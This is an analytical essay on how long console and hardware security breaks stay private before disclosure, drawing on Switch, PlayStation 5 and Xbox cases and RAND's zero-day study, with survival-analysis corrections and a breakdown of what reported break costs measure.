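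*Vulnerability Disclosure* (Temkin, 2018) described the flaw on behalf of ReSwitched and set public disclosure for 15 June 2018, or earlier if another group released a working version first. Temkin explained that other groups seemed to have the same exploit or an equivalent one, and that Team-Xecuter had announced it would sell access to such an exploit. Temkin considered prompt publication fairer to owners because they could then judge the risk for themselves. Until then, only the holders of the exploit had known about it.

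fail0verflow had similar worries. In fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the team wrote that past consoles had made them wary of releasing exploits, because people might use them mainly for piracy. They released this one because the flaw was "so obvious that multiple people have independently discovered it by now". At best another homebrew team would publish it, they reasoned, and at worst "a certain piracy modchip team" would get there first. The flaw became public on 23 April, 53 days before Temkin's planned date.

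Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose that *n* people hold the same secret and that each has a chance *q* of publishing it in any month. Then:

*chance that it is still private after t months = (1 − q)^(n × t)*

If *q* is 5 percent, a secret has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year with one holder and a 5 percent chance with five. The formula treats the holders' decisions as independent, but on the Switch they were not. Temkin's timetable explicitly depended on what other groups did, and fail0verflow published because they expected somebody else to. When holders know about each other, the secret comes out sooner than the formula predicts.

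Flaws that are easy to find therefore tend to become public quickly, while flaws that only one team can find may stay private for a long time. This fits the Switch table, where the security coprocessor flaws took unusual skill to exploit and had the longest lags. As a result, the public record is most likely to be missing breaks by the most capable attackers.

### The PlayStation 5 keys

fail0verflow handled the PlayStation 5 differently. In November 2021, a year after the console went on sale, the team posted that they had all of its symmetric root keys. A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts, and these keys unlock the console's firmware. Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone* reported that the team had obtained the keys through software alone. When somebody asked whether Sony could easily replace them, the team answered "No." They posted a screenshot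 as evidence and did not publish the keys.

At about the same time, Andy Nguyen, a security engineer at Google, posted a picture of a retail PlayStation 5 with its debug settings switched on. Nguyen had "no plans for disclosure". In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier (2021) relayed a report that discussed the two findings together and described what decrypted firmware might lead to, including Linux and pirated games.

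Four years later, some PlayStation 5 keys did come out. Late on 31 December 2025, people who study the console began discussing data that allegedly contained its boot ROM keys, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak* (2026). Sony cannot change those keys in chips it has already sold. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* reported that hackers could use the keys to decrypt and study the console's bootloader, but that the leak would not produce a jailbreak by itself because the console has other defences.

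Neither report connects the leaked keys with the ones fail0verflow had described. If they are the same, they stayed private for almost 50 months, more than four times the median for the Switch's hardware flaws. Otherwise, fail0verflow's keys have no known disclosure date. An analyst can record the first discovery as "November 2021, claimed" but has to leave the disclosure date blank.

Under the coding rule, neither event is a break, because reading a console's firmware is not the same as running unapproved code on it. Private keys still matter to the estimate because anyone who could decrypt the firmware in 2021 had a head start of several years in looking for flaws, and outsiders could not see that work.

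### RAND's study of 207 secret exploits

A wiki can list only the flaws that have become public. Measuring how long flaws stay private requires records of privately known flaws, including those that are still secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and a colleague at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, presents such data on 207 exploits for zero-days, software flaws for which the maker has published no fix. The exploits came from a private research group, which the study calls BUSBY to protect its identity, and cover the years 2002 to 2016. Of the 207, 55 targeted Microsoft products, 39 Linux and 14 Apple products.

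According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for nation-states, and more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, who carried out the study, therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which counts the flaws that were still secret as well as those that had been exposed.

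| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the flaws had become public within | 1.51 years |
| A quarter were still private after | 9.53 years |
| Average life expectancy | 6.9 years |

The average is less reliable than the other two figures. Ablon took it from the area under an exponential curve, which assumes that flaws become public at a constant rate. With an average life of 6.9 years, a constant rate would expose the first quarter of the flaws after 2.0 years and leave a quarter private after 9.6. The 9.6-year figure matches the data almost exactly, but the 2.0-year figure is about half a year too late. Some flaws evidently came out quickly, and the rest were harder to find.

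RAND also measured rediscovery, the share of BUSBY's flaws that other people found and disclosed. Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into equal intervals. During each interval, BUSBY's researchers added the new flaws they found to its stock. At the end of the interval, Ablon and Bogart counted the flaws in the stock that had become public, removed them and carried the rest into the next interval. The rediscovery rate is the median share removed across intervals.

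| Length of interval | Share of the stock that became public |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| 365 days | 5.7% |
| the whole 14 years | 40% |

These rates don't convert into one another by simple multiplication. A constant rate of 5.7 percent a year would expose 56 percent of a stock of flaws over 14 years, but BUSBY found many of its flaws late in the period, so they had less time to come out. The yearly rate also looks low compared with the life expectancy, since an average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13 percent of flaws come out each year. The 5.7 percent is lower partly because it includes flaws that BUSBY found halfway through a year, which were at risk of exposure for only six months of it, and partly because it is a median, which doesn't reflect how many flaws came out in the worst years. The survival figures are a better guide to how long a private break stays private.

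The flaws RAND studied stayed secret much longer than the Switch's hardware flaws. A quarter of them stayed secret for more than nine years, while the longest lag in the Switch table is just over two. Part of the gap exists because Switchbrew cannot list a flaw that is still secret, whereas RAND could. Motives also contribute, since BUSBY's members wanted their flaws to stay secret and most console hobbyists intend to publish eventually.

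### How far RAND's figures carry

Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. The data were too few to show whether any type of flaw stayed private longer than another. Ablon also found it misleading to call a flaw simply "alive" or "dead", and used at least seven categories, including "immortal" for flaws in products that the maker no longer updates.

That category is the closest match to a boot ROM flaw, which the maker cannot fix on machines it has sold. A vendor could patch most of the flaws in RAND's data, or a programmer could remove them by rewriting the code for an unrelated reason. Neither can happen to a boot ROM flaw, so it should stay secret longer. But because the code never changes, every new attacker can study the same few thousand instructions for as long as the device exists. We can't tell from the RAND data which effect is larger.

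American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for their own use. In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, Clary (2017) also objected that RAND measured how often a flaw known to one private group became known to the public, while critics of secret stockpiles mostly want to know how often a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Ablon acknowledged the problem too, and said that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

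Clary noted that foreign services might search quite different software, which would make RAND's rediscovery rate too high for them. The rate could also be too low, because a rival that finds a flaw and stays quiet leaves no public trace. The rate doesn't cover theft either. Clary pointed to the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks, which had exposed American agencies' hacking tools without anyone rediscovering the flaws.

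Some people who traded in exploits disputed RAND's numbers. Logan Brown, head of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days for defence and attack, told Motherboard that the average life was closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. If exploits become public at a constant rate, RAND's average of 6.9 years implies that 65 percent stay private for more than three years, compared with 5 percent if the average is one year.

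Brown may have been thinking only of exploits that had already become public, which would shorten the average for the same reason that dropping the PlayStation 3 shortened Steil's. An exploit that several customers buy and use also has more chances to be exposed than one that a private group keeps in its files. Brown's own explanation was that patching and disclosure had become much more common over about the previous five years. RAND's average covers 14 years, so it could hide such a change. Ablon listed the effect of a flaw's discovery year among the questions that needed more research. Until somebody answers that question, it is more honest to estimate the average life of a professionally held secret as one to seven years than to give either figure alone.

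Buyers can keep a break private too. In March 2016 the FBI paid unnamed researchers to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino shooters, and it seemingly did not tell Apple which flaw they had used. The public learned that somebody could defeat the phone's lock, but not how or since when. That is enough to record a private break if the only question is whether the lock has held, but Apple also needed the method to fix the flaw. The lag before a break is disclosed is separate from the lag before its method is disclosed, and a record should show which one it uses.

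The FBI acted similarly in February 2015, when it used a flaw unknown to the public to hack more than 8,000 computers and then declined to describe the flaw to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In both cases people knew that an exploit existed, but a customer with less reason to explain its methods could use one for years without the public finding out.

### Rediscovery with AI tools in 2026

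RAND's data end in 2016, when people searched for flaws with much weaker tools. A dispute over the PlayStation 5 in 2026 suggests that flaws have become harder to keep private. Nguyen found a flaw in the console's hypervisor in 2025 and kept it private while using it to develop a version of Linux for the console, according to Multiplayer.it's *Hacker segnala una falla a Sony* (2026). The plan was to keep the flaw private until after the release of *GTA 6*, set for 19 November 2026. Owners would have to update their consoles to play the game, and the updated consoles could still run Linux if Sony did not know about the flaw.

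A hacker known as Jordy found the same flaw with the help of generative AI. According to 3DM's *黑客借助生成式AI发现PS5漏洞 上报索尼获5万美元奖金* (2026), Jordy said the two had at first agreed not to report it, but then another researcher also found it using AI. Jordy feared losing the chance of a reward and was under pressure from a family illness, so Jordy reported the flaw to Sony through the bounty platform HackerOne and received $50,000. Nguyen then left the Linux project. Rudra (2026) wrote on 17 September in *The Famed PS5 Linux Project Lead Quits Over a Premature Exploit Report* that Nguyen blamed AI-assisted bug reporters who had ignored a request to wait. Zwiezen (2026) wrote in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* that the planned Linux for newer consoles might now never appear.

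The flaw stayed hidden from Sony for between 8 and 20 months, from Nguyen's discovery to Jordy's report. That lag is normal compared with those in the Switch table, but at least three people found the flaw within that time, and AI helped at least two of them.

The reward gave Jordy a reason to tell Sony, but a researcher who is refused a reward may make the flaw public. Parreno (2026), in *PS5 Might Have A Real And Dangerous Jailbreak Coming Soon*, reported on 4 September that Jordy had found two other flaws in the PlayStation 5. HackerOne replied that somebody else had already reported them, so he would not be paid, and Jordy announced that an exploit for them would soon be public.

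By the end of September, anyone could download a jailbreak named Relapse, which worked on most versions of the console's firmware but not the newest, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). On 20 October, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) described a video of an apparent kernel exploit for the newest version. Under the coding rule, the video would count towards a break only once someone outside the team confirmed it.

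3DM concludes that AI-assisted rediscovery makes it hard for the homebrew community to keep flaws private for long. The reasoning is sound, since more finders means more people who might publish or claim a reward, but the evidence is thin. Journalists wrote about these flaws because their finders had quarrelled, and a flaw that nobody rediscovers does not make the news. If 3DM is right, RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year is too low for 2026. AI tools would then shorten the time to a public break, because attackers would find flaws sooner and could keep them private for less time.

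### How much of the time to break was lag

For a few consoles, the record includes both the private and public dates of the same break, so we can compare the lag between them with the total time to break.

| Break | Private | Public | Lag, months | Time to public break, months | Lag as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360, hypervisor | 16 November 2006 | 30 December 2006 | 1.4 | 13 | 11% |
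| Switch, boot ROM | January 2018 | 23 April 2018 | 2.7–3.7 | 14 | 20–27% |
| Xbox One, boot ROM | 12 May, in a year from 2022 to 2025 | March 2026 | 10–46 | 148 | 7–31% |

Attackers had control of the Switch from the boot ROM 10 or 11 months after the console's release in March 2017, about three months before the break became public. In all three cases, the public date makes the lock look stronger than it was, but by less than half.

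Subtracting the Switch's median lag of 11.5 months from other devices' times to break would be wrong. Hackers publicly broke half of the devices in Steil's 2007 table within three months of release, so the subtraction would date those breaks to before the devices went on sale. The PSP lasted two months, so its lag cannot have been longer than that. A lag can be long only if the lock lasted a long time in public, so correcting for the lag matters most for the devices that people cite as the strongest. Relapse came out almost six years after the PlayStation 5 went on sale, and fail0verflow says it had held the root keys for nearly five of those years. Hackers had published other exploits for the console before Relapse, but Relapse worked on more firmware versions, as TechSpot notes.

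## Correct the estimate for breaks still hidden

Somebody may already have privately broken some of the restrictions that have no public break, so a record of public breaks can overstate how many restrictions still hold. An analyst can estimate the size of this error from a plausible figure for the disclosure lag.

### A model of private breaks and lags

Let *f(s)* be the density of private break times, meaning how likely it is that somebody first breaks a restriction around time *s* after release. Let *G(u)* be the chance that a lag lasts no longer than *u*. A private break at time *s* is public by time *t* only if its lag is at most *t* − *s*. Adding up the possibilities for every *s* gives

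*chance of a public break by time t = ∫₀ᵗ f(s) G(t − s) ds*

Suppose attackers privately break restrictions at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, so that the average restriction lasts five years. Suppose also that the lag between a private break and its disclosure is exponential with an average of two years, so a break that is still secret has the same chance of coming out each month, however long it has been hidden. The table follows 1,000 restrictions for five years.

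| Year of the private break | Restrictions broken | Of these, public by the end of year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 162 |
| 2 | 148 | 123 |
| 3 | 122 | 87 |
| 4 | 99 | 52 |
| 5 | 81 | 18 |
| All five (rounded separately) | 632 | 442 |

After five years, attackers have broken 63 percent of the restrictions, but the public knows of breaks in only 44 percent. The other 558 look unbroken, but about 34 percent of them are broken. Most breaks from the first year are public by then, while most from the fifth year are still secret.

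Observing the restrictions for longer doesn't remove the problem. After ten years, 39 percent of the apparent survivors are privately broken, and the share levels off at 40 percent. If breaks instead stay secret for 6.9 years on average, which is RAND's figure for secret software exploits, only 21 percent of the restrictions are publicly broken after five years, and 54 percent of the apparent survivors are privately broken. That share reaches 73 percent after ten years and keeps rising towards 100 percent, because attackers break restrictions faster than the breaks become public.

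In practice, an analyst knows the public share and has to work back to the private break rate. The next table gives the private break rate that would produce the same public record, 44 percent after five years, under three assumptions about the lag.

| Average lag assumed | Private break rate, per year | Average time to private break | Apparent survivors already broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.12 | 8.6 years | 0% |
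| 2 years | 0.20 | 5 years | 34% |
| 6.9 years | 1.09 | 11 months | 99% |

The same public record is therefore consistent with an average lock life of more than eight years or less than one year. The choice of lag affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation.

### Why RAND's lag may not fit a console

RAND measured how long single software flaws stay private, but the model requires the lag for a whole restriction. A restriction is publicly broken as soon as anyone publishes a method that breaks it. If four groups each hold a different method, and each method stays private for 6.9 years on average, the first of the four becomes public after about 1.7 years.

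Other differences make the lag longer. An attacker who loses one flaw to a software update can switch to another, so a restriction can stay privately broken for longer than any single flaw stays secret. Ablon advised people who use exploits to keep a few for each software package and to rely on a single flaw only for short-term operations. An update can also remove a flaw before anybody publicly demonstrates a break, and then the private break never appears in the public record.

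The two periods may also start at different points, such as when someone finds a flaw or when they have a working exploit. These points were usually close together in RAND's data, where attackers developed more than 70 percent of the exploits in a month or less. The gap can be longer for hardware. For example, hackers suspected the Switch flaw long before they confirmed it.

The model also assumes that the lag is unrelated to how long a lock lasted. If breaks of harder locks stay secret longer, as the Switch's security coprocessor flaws suggest, the model underestimates how many of the oldest seemingly unbroken locks have already been broken.

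### Why the observed lags are too short

Using lags from hardware instead of RAND's figure would avoid some of these problems, but the hardware data omit breaks that are still secret, and those tend to have long lags. Statisticians call this right truncation. It differs from right censoring, where the analyst knows that the unfinished case exists.

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, illustrate the effect with 304 people in England who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 31 March could be in the sample only if they died within about five days. The average time from first symptoms to death in the sample was 7.1 days. Correcting for the truncation with one standard statistical model raised the estimated average to between 19 and 36 days, depending on the method.

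The bias is just as large in the worked example. If the true average lag is two years, the breaks disclosed by the end of year five have an average lag of only 1.2 years. If the true average is 6.9 years, the observed average is 1.6 years. An analyst with only disclosed breaks would see almost the same figure in both cases, even though the private break rates that fit a given public record differ by more than a factor of five.

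### How AIDS researchers corrected for late reports

Public health researchers faced this problem in the 1980s, when reports of AIDS cases could take years to reach the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Harris estimated in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* that doctors had diagnosed 42,670 cases by the end of March 1987, when the CDC had reported 33,350. About 5 percent of reports took more than three years to arrive.

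*Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) gives the usual correction and applies it to people infected through blood transfusions. The method runs time backwards from the second event to the first, so the missing long lags become late entries, which a version of the Kaplan-Meier estimate can handle. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (Brookmeyer and Liao, 1990) and *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) extend the approach to test whether lags differ between groups. An analyst could use these extensions to compare hobbyists' lags with commercial sellers'.

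The invented data below show how the correction works for hardware. Observation runs through the end of 2025, and each cell counts private breaks that later became public.

| Year discovered | Public the same year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later | Public so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 2 | – | 9 |
| 2024 | 4 | 3 | – | – | 7 |
| 2025 | 4 | – | – | – | 4 |

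Of the 30 disclosed breaks, 16 (53 percent) were disclosed in the year they were discovered. That share is too high because any disclosed break discovered in 2025 must have been disclosed that same year. The correction starts with the longest lag between discovery and disclosure and proceeds to shorter ones.

1. For each break, note its lag and the longest lag it could have shown by the end of 2025. For a break from 2023, that is two years.
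2. Only the ten breaks from 2022 could have shown a lag of three years. One of them did, so 90 percent of lags are two years or shorter.
3. Breaks from 2022 and 2023 could have shown a lag of two years. Of the 18 with lags of two years or less, 14 had a lag of one year or less, which is 78 percent.
4. Breaks from 2022 to 2024 could have shown a lag of one year. Of the 21 with lags of one year or less, 12 came out in the year of discovery, which is 57 percent.
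5. Multiply the fractions. The share of lags of one year or less is 0.90 × 0.78 = 70 percent, and the share that came out in the same year is 0.70 × 0.57 = 40 percent.
6. Divide each year's count by the share that should be public by now. For 2025 this gives 4 / 0.40 = 10 breaks, for 2024 it gives 7 / 0.70 = 10, and for 2023 it gives 9 / 0.90 = 10.

The corrected total is 40 breaks, ten of which are still private. The average lag rises from eight months to a year.

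The last step works well when reports are plentiful and lags are stable. Harris (2022), in *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays*, applied it to COVID-19 cases in New York City. By 26 September 2020, the city had reported 456 cases diagnosed on 21 September. Harris estimated that these were 87 percent of that day's cases, which implied a total of 524. The city eventually reported 513.

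### Where the correction stops working

The steps above don't account for lags longer than three years, because no break in the table could have had a longer one. If hackers had found another ten breaks every year and kept them all secret for a decade, the table would look the same. Seaman and colleagues show that the share of lags longer than the observation window could be anywhere from zero to almost all. Fitting a smooth curve to the data gives a figure for that share, but the figure depends on the choice of curve, and a good fit to the short lags doesn't confirm it.

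The CDC had a mild form of this problem when it assumed that no report would take longer than 61 months. *The assumption of no long reporting delays may result in underestimates* (Cooley, Hamill and colleagues, 1993) estimated that 5.9 percent of reports would take longer, and that the CDC's assumption had lowered its estimate of total cases by 6.2 percent. The error was small because doctors had no reason to hide their reports. The missing share could be far larger for breaks that somebody is selling or using.

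The correction leaves the median lag for the Switch's hardware flaws at 11.5 months. Hackers had found all nine flaws by May 2020, so even the newest could have shown a lag of five years by 2025, but the longest lag was just over two years. Every flaw therefore counts at every step of the correction. The absence of lags between two and five years is some evidence that such lags are rare among hobbyists who eventually publish, but it is no evidence about people who never meant to publish. Seaman and colleagues give a similar warning about COVID-19 patients on ventilators, who might form a separate group with much longer times to death.

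The correction also assumes that lags have not changed over time. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, which deals with European HIV data, explains that no method can estimate lags without some such assumption. AIDS reporting was getting slower when Harris studied it. In 2026, software flaws seem to be staying secret for less time. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, wrote that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. If new hardware breaks also become public faster than old ones did, dividing recent counts by the old shares would overstate how many are still hidden.

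### Breaks that nobody ever discloses

Some breaks may stay secret for good. Picken, Plona and colleagues found a comparable gap in AIDS reporting, where 24 of 291 cases in a Cleveland hospital's records (8 percent) had never reached the state health departments. They could measure the gap because the hospital had its own list of patients, but nobody keeps such a list of private breaks.

Without one, *k* public breaks among *n* restrictions prove only that the true share of broken restrictions lies between *k*/*n* and 1. If a share *h* of all breaks eventually becomes public, and enough time has passed for those to come out, then

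*true broken share = k / (n × h)*

Suppose 40 of 100 old restrictions are publicly broken. If 92 percent of breaks become public, as in the Cleveland records, attackers have broken about 43 of the 100. If only half become public, they have broken 80. The public record cannot show which is right, because *h* depends on breaks missing from it.

Evidence from outside the usual channels, most commonly independent rediscovery, can raise the lower limit. Switchbrew lists independent finders for five of the nine hardware flaws and says others "almost surely" found a sixth. So several groups often know about the same flaw before anyone publishes it, and one group's announcement can prompt the others to say when they found it. A refused reward can also reveal an earlier finder, as happened with two of the PlayStation 5 flaws Jordy found.

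Leaked documents from a maker or an exploit seller may list breaks that neither wanted to publicise, often with dates. Court records can also reveal such breaks, and may include sworn testimony about the method. But they cover only people who were caught or sued, and an accusation doesn't prove that a method worked.

Pirated goods can reveal a break even when no document describes it. If traders sell copied games that run on a console with no public break, somebody must have defeated the copy check. A copy that nobody can run on a retail machine, such as the early copy of an Xbox One game, isn't evidence of a break.

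If nine of 20 restrictions have been broken publicly and such evidence shows that three more were broken privately, the lower limit on the share broken rises from 45 to 60 percent. The upper limit stays at 100 percent unless an analyst can show that nobody has broken a particular restriction. The absence of pirated copies of popular games is a good sign that no commercial pirate has broken a console, but it is weak evidence that nobody has read the console's secrets and kept quiet.

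### Estimating the total from overlapping finders

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it and counting the tagged fish in a second catch. The more tagged fish in the second catch, the smaller the population is likely to be, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects remain in a program after two people have inspected it. If the first finder lists *n₁* flaws, the second lists *n₂* and *m* are on both lists, then

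*estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m*

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and six are the same. The second team found 30 percent of the first team's flaws. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, its 15 are 30 percent of a total of 50. Together the teams found 29, so 21 would still be hidden. The method suits a boot ROM better than most software, because the code never changes between the two searches.

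Neither team has found those 21 flaws, and perhaps nobody has. Estimating how many *restrictions* somebody has broken requires two lists of broken restrictions. One might come from hobbyists' wikis and the other from lawsuits against sellers of piracy devices.

In either case, the calculation works only if being on one list makes a flaw or restriction neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when finders share tools or information. If both teams in the example had used the same program, they might have found 12 flaws in common instead of six. The estimated total would then fall from 50 to 25. The teams would know of 23 flaws and conclude that only two remained, although the actual number of flaws had not changed.

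The formula fails even more clearly on the Switch data. SciresM found six hardware flaws and hexkyz found five, with four in common. The formula gives 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5 flaws in total, but Switchbrew lists nine. The two hackers had worked together on at least two of the four, so the overlap partly reflects their cooperation.

AI tools now create the same problem on a large scale. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the kernel's security team was seeing duplicate reports every day, which "never happened before". The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Two researchers who get the same result from similar models are closer to one independent finder than to two. A large overlap in their findings could mean that few flaws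 remain, or only that the models miss the same ones.

Easy flaws also increase the overlap between finders, even when they work separately, because everyone finds those flaws first. The search then looks nearly complete while the hard flaws remain. A list of broken consoles would have this problem too, since hobbyists and pirates both prefer popular machines. Sellers also reuse hobbyists' methods, which adds to the overlap.

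Other errors make the estimate too large. The overlap will be too small if two teams avoid each other's work, or if an analyst fails to notice that two reports describe the same flaw. Ecologists call the false extra animals created by such missed matches "ghosts", as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for flaws found by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs) because the searches are not independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause.

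Measured overlap also varies widely between products. On a panel with Ablon, Trey Herr presented a study of 2,649 software flaws that he conducted with Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris. More than one party had found 2.4 percent of the flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL, 6.2 percent in the Chrome browser, 17.1 percent in Firefox and 21.9 percent in Android. An analyst who used one product's rate to estimate hidden flaws in another could be wrong by a factor of nine, before allowing for any difference between software and hardware.

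## Work out what a reported cost to break measures

Reports of a break often give a cost as well as a date, and the cost is usually small. Andrew Huang put the cost of his break of the original Xbox at about $50. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) describes a break of an Nvidia mining card. Neither the $50 nor the $8 covers the device, the engineer's time or the money spent by people who tried and failed. Before using such a number, an analyst has to find out which cost it measures.

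### Six quantities that people call the cost

| Quantity | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Parts and tools for the attack | $159 in parts for DDRop, a 2026 attack on servers |
| Labour | Hours of work, at some wage | Three weeks of Huang's spare time |
| Devices destroyed | Units ruined along the way | One Xbox |
| First break | All of the above, plus failed attempts | Rarely published |
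| Repeat | Breaking one more device with a known method | About $150 for a PlayStation 3 dongle, by one reader's account |
| Market price | What a buyer pays for an exploit | $50,000 for Jordy's PlayStation 5 flaw |

The first break and the repeats combine into an average. If the first break costs *F* and each repeat costs *r*, then for *n* devices

*average cost per device = F/n + r*

Suppose *F* is $500,000 and *r* is $200. Opening a single device costs $500,200. Opening 1,000 devices costs $700 each, and at 100,000 devices the average falls to $205. Both $500,000 and $200 are accurate figures for this lock, so a defender can quote the first and a critic the second.

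### Huang's $50

*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang, 2002) compares several ways of reading the secret code in the Xbox's boot ROM. It gives an unusually full account of their costs, including those of methods Huang decided against.

| Approach | Huang's estimate |
|---|---|
| Open the chip and photograph its layers | Difficult and expensive; needs an electron microscope |
| Put the processor in a socket | Hundreds to thousands of dollars for the socket |
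| Monitor the main memory | Four adapters at about $600 each |
| Monitor the link between two chips with a commercial analyser | Over $25,000, plus a high-end logic analyser |
| Monitor the same link with a home-made board | About $50 per board |

A security engineer who had priced the attack from equipment catalogues would have been wrong by a factor of at least 500. According to Huang, Microsoft had assumed that the link's speed was protection enough. But cheap prototyping services had made it possible for "even poor students" to build a device that could keep up.

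The $50 leaves out several things Huang already had or was given. He connected his board to a second one, which he had built earlier for his thesis, and he estimated that a newer chip suitable for that purpose would cost about another $50. He had also gained design experience during his doctorate. The console was evidently a Christmas present, since he thanks the giver for "such an interesting toy". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, provided legal counsel.

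His three weeks cover the design of the board and its capture circuit, including five days of waiting for the manufacturer. They do not cover his earlier work, when a decoy Microsoft had planted in the console's memory misled him. If the three weeks came to 60 hours of work, and an engineer's time is worth $50 an hour, the labour cost $3,000, or 60 times the cost of the parts.

People who remembered the break disagreed about its cost. In the comments under *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a reader named John recalled that the university had provided "pretty expensive" equipment, and added that developing a hack can destroy several consoles. Domke replied that Huang had destroyed only one, out of curiosity, and that the break had not required it. He put the equipment at under about $200, including some components that Huang got as free samples. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because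 John was counting the equipment's value rather than what Huang had paid, as Domke was.

The $50 may not have been the lowest possible cost either. In an addendum, Huang reported that a hacker called visor had found a weakness that let an attacker bypass the secret code. A published cost applies to one method, and someone may later find a cheaper one.

### Count the teams that failed

Suppose five teams each spend $100,000 trying to break a lock, and one succeeds. The successful team publishes its method and its budget, so the reported cost is $100,000. The five together spent $500,000 to produce one break. In general,

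*spending per break = total spending by everyone who tried / number of breaks*

If all the teams spend the same amount, the total cost per success is the published figure multiplied by the number of teams per success. The published figure is closer to the total when the unsuccessful teams give up early. If the other four had stopped at $50,000 each, the total would be $300,000.

The right figure depends on the question. A government asking whether a single team with $100,000 could break the lock should put the chance at one in five. A company that plans to keep paying teams until one succeeds should budget $500,000.

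Money spent trying to break a lock that nobody has broken is also evidence, like the months an unbroken console has been on sale. If all five teams had failed, the 3/*T* limit would apply with *T* in dollars instead of years. The highest plausible break rate would be 3 breaks per $500,000, so the average spending per break would be at least about $167,000. This assumes each dollar is equally likely to produce a break, which is doubtful if all five teams tried the same idea.

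Failed attempts are even harder to find than unbroken devices, because a console that nobody broke still appears in a sales catalogue, while a team that gave up usually leaves no record. Academics rarely publish attacks that did not work. The practical course is to report the successful team's spending as a minimum for the first break, and to say how many other attempts are known.

### Later attackers pay less for the method

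A second team can read the first team's paper, so its costs may reveal little about how hard the restriction was to break. If the first team spent $100,000 and the second copies its method for $200, the average of $50,100 is not a good estimate for either a first break or a repeat. This error doesn't cancel the one from unseen failures, because leaving out failures makes the first break look too cheap and counting a copy as a first break makes it look cheaper still.

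The cost of repeating a break depends largely on whether devices share the same secret. Every Xbox contained the same one, so nobody had to build Huang's board again. As The Register's *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key* put it, "if you've got one, you've got them all". If each device has its own secret, or the attack requires physical access to the hardware every time, the attacker pays for parts, access and labour on each machine.

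A break can also make repeating it more expensive, as happened with Nvidia's CMP 170HX. Nvidia sold this mining card in 2021 with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory, although its chip is closely related to that of the A100, an AI accelerator. In the summer of 2026, standalone software unlocked much of the hidden memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* put the price of a card at $250. By 8 August, MPAK (2026) was reporting in *Старенькие майнинговые карты Nvidia CMP 170HX взлетели в цене на порядок* that prices had risen about tenfold. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* describes a rise from $100–$200 to $1,200–$2,000.

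In November an engineer known as Kate went further and unlocked the full 80 gigabytes with a voltage glitch. This is the break that Leong's headline puts at $8. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* gives the price of a card by then as $2,500 and compares the unlocked card with a $20,000 A100. The $8 is therefore about 0.3 percent of what a newcomer would have to spend on the card and the hack together, and the card is expensive because the restriction is broken.

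The repeat cost also has to include the units on which the method fails. Digital Citizen notes that Nvidia may have switched off some of the cards' memory because it failed quality tests, and that 32 to 40 gigabytes was often the realistic amount after the software unlock. If only half of the cards reached the capacity a buyer needed, and the rest were worthless to that buyer, each usable card would cost $5,000 rather than $2,500.

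### Attacks on trusted execution environments

The lowest costs published in recent years come from physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors. Cloud companies use three main TEEs: Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. All three encrypt the data in the server's memory and support attestation, in which the processor signs a statement of what code it is running.

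Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Made public | Stated equipment cost | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | about $10 | SEV-SNP attestation |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | under $50 | Protection of SGX memory against reading and writing |
| WireTap | 2025 | about $1,000 | Secrecy of SGX attestation keys |
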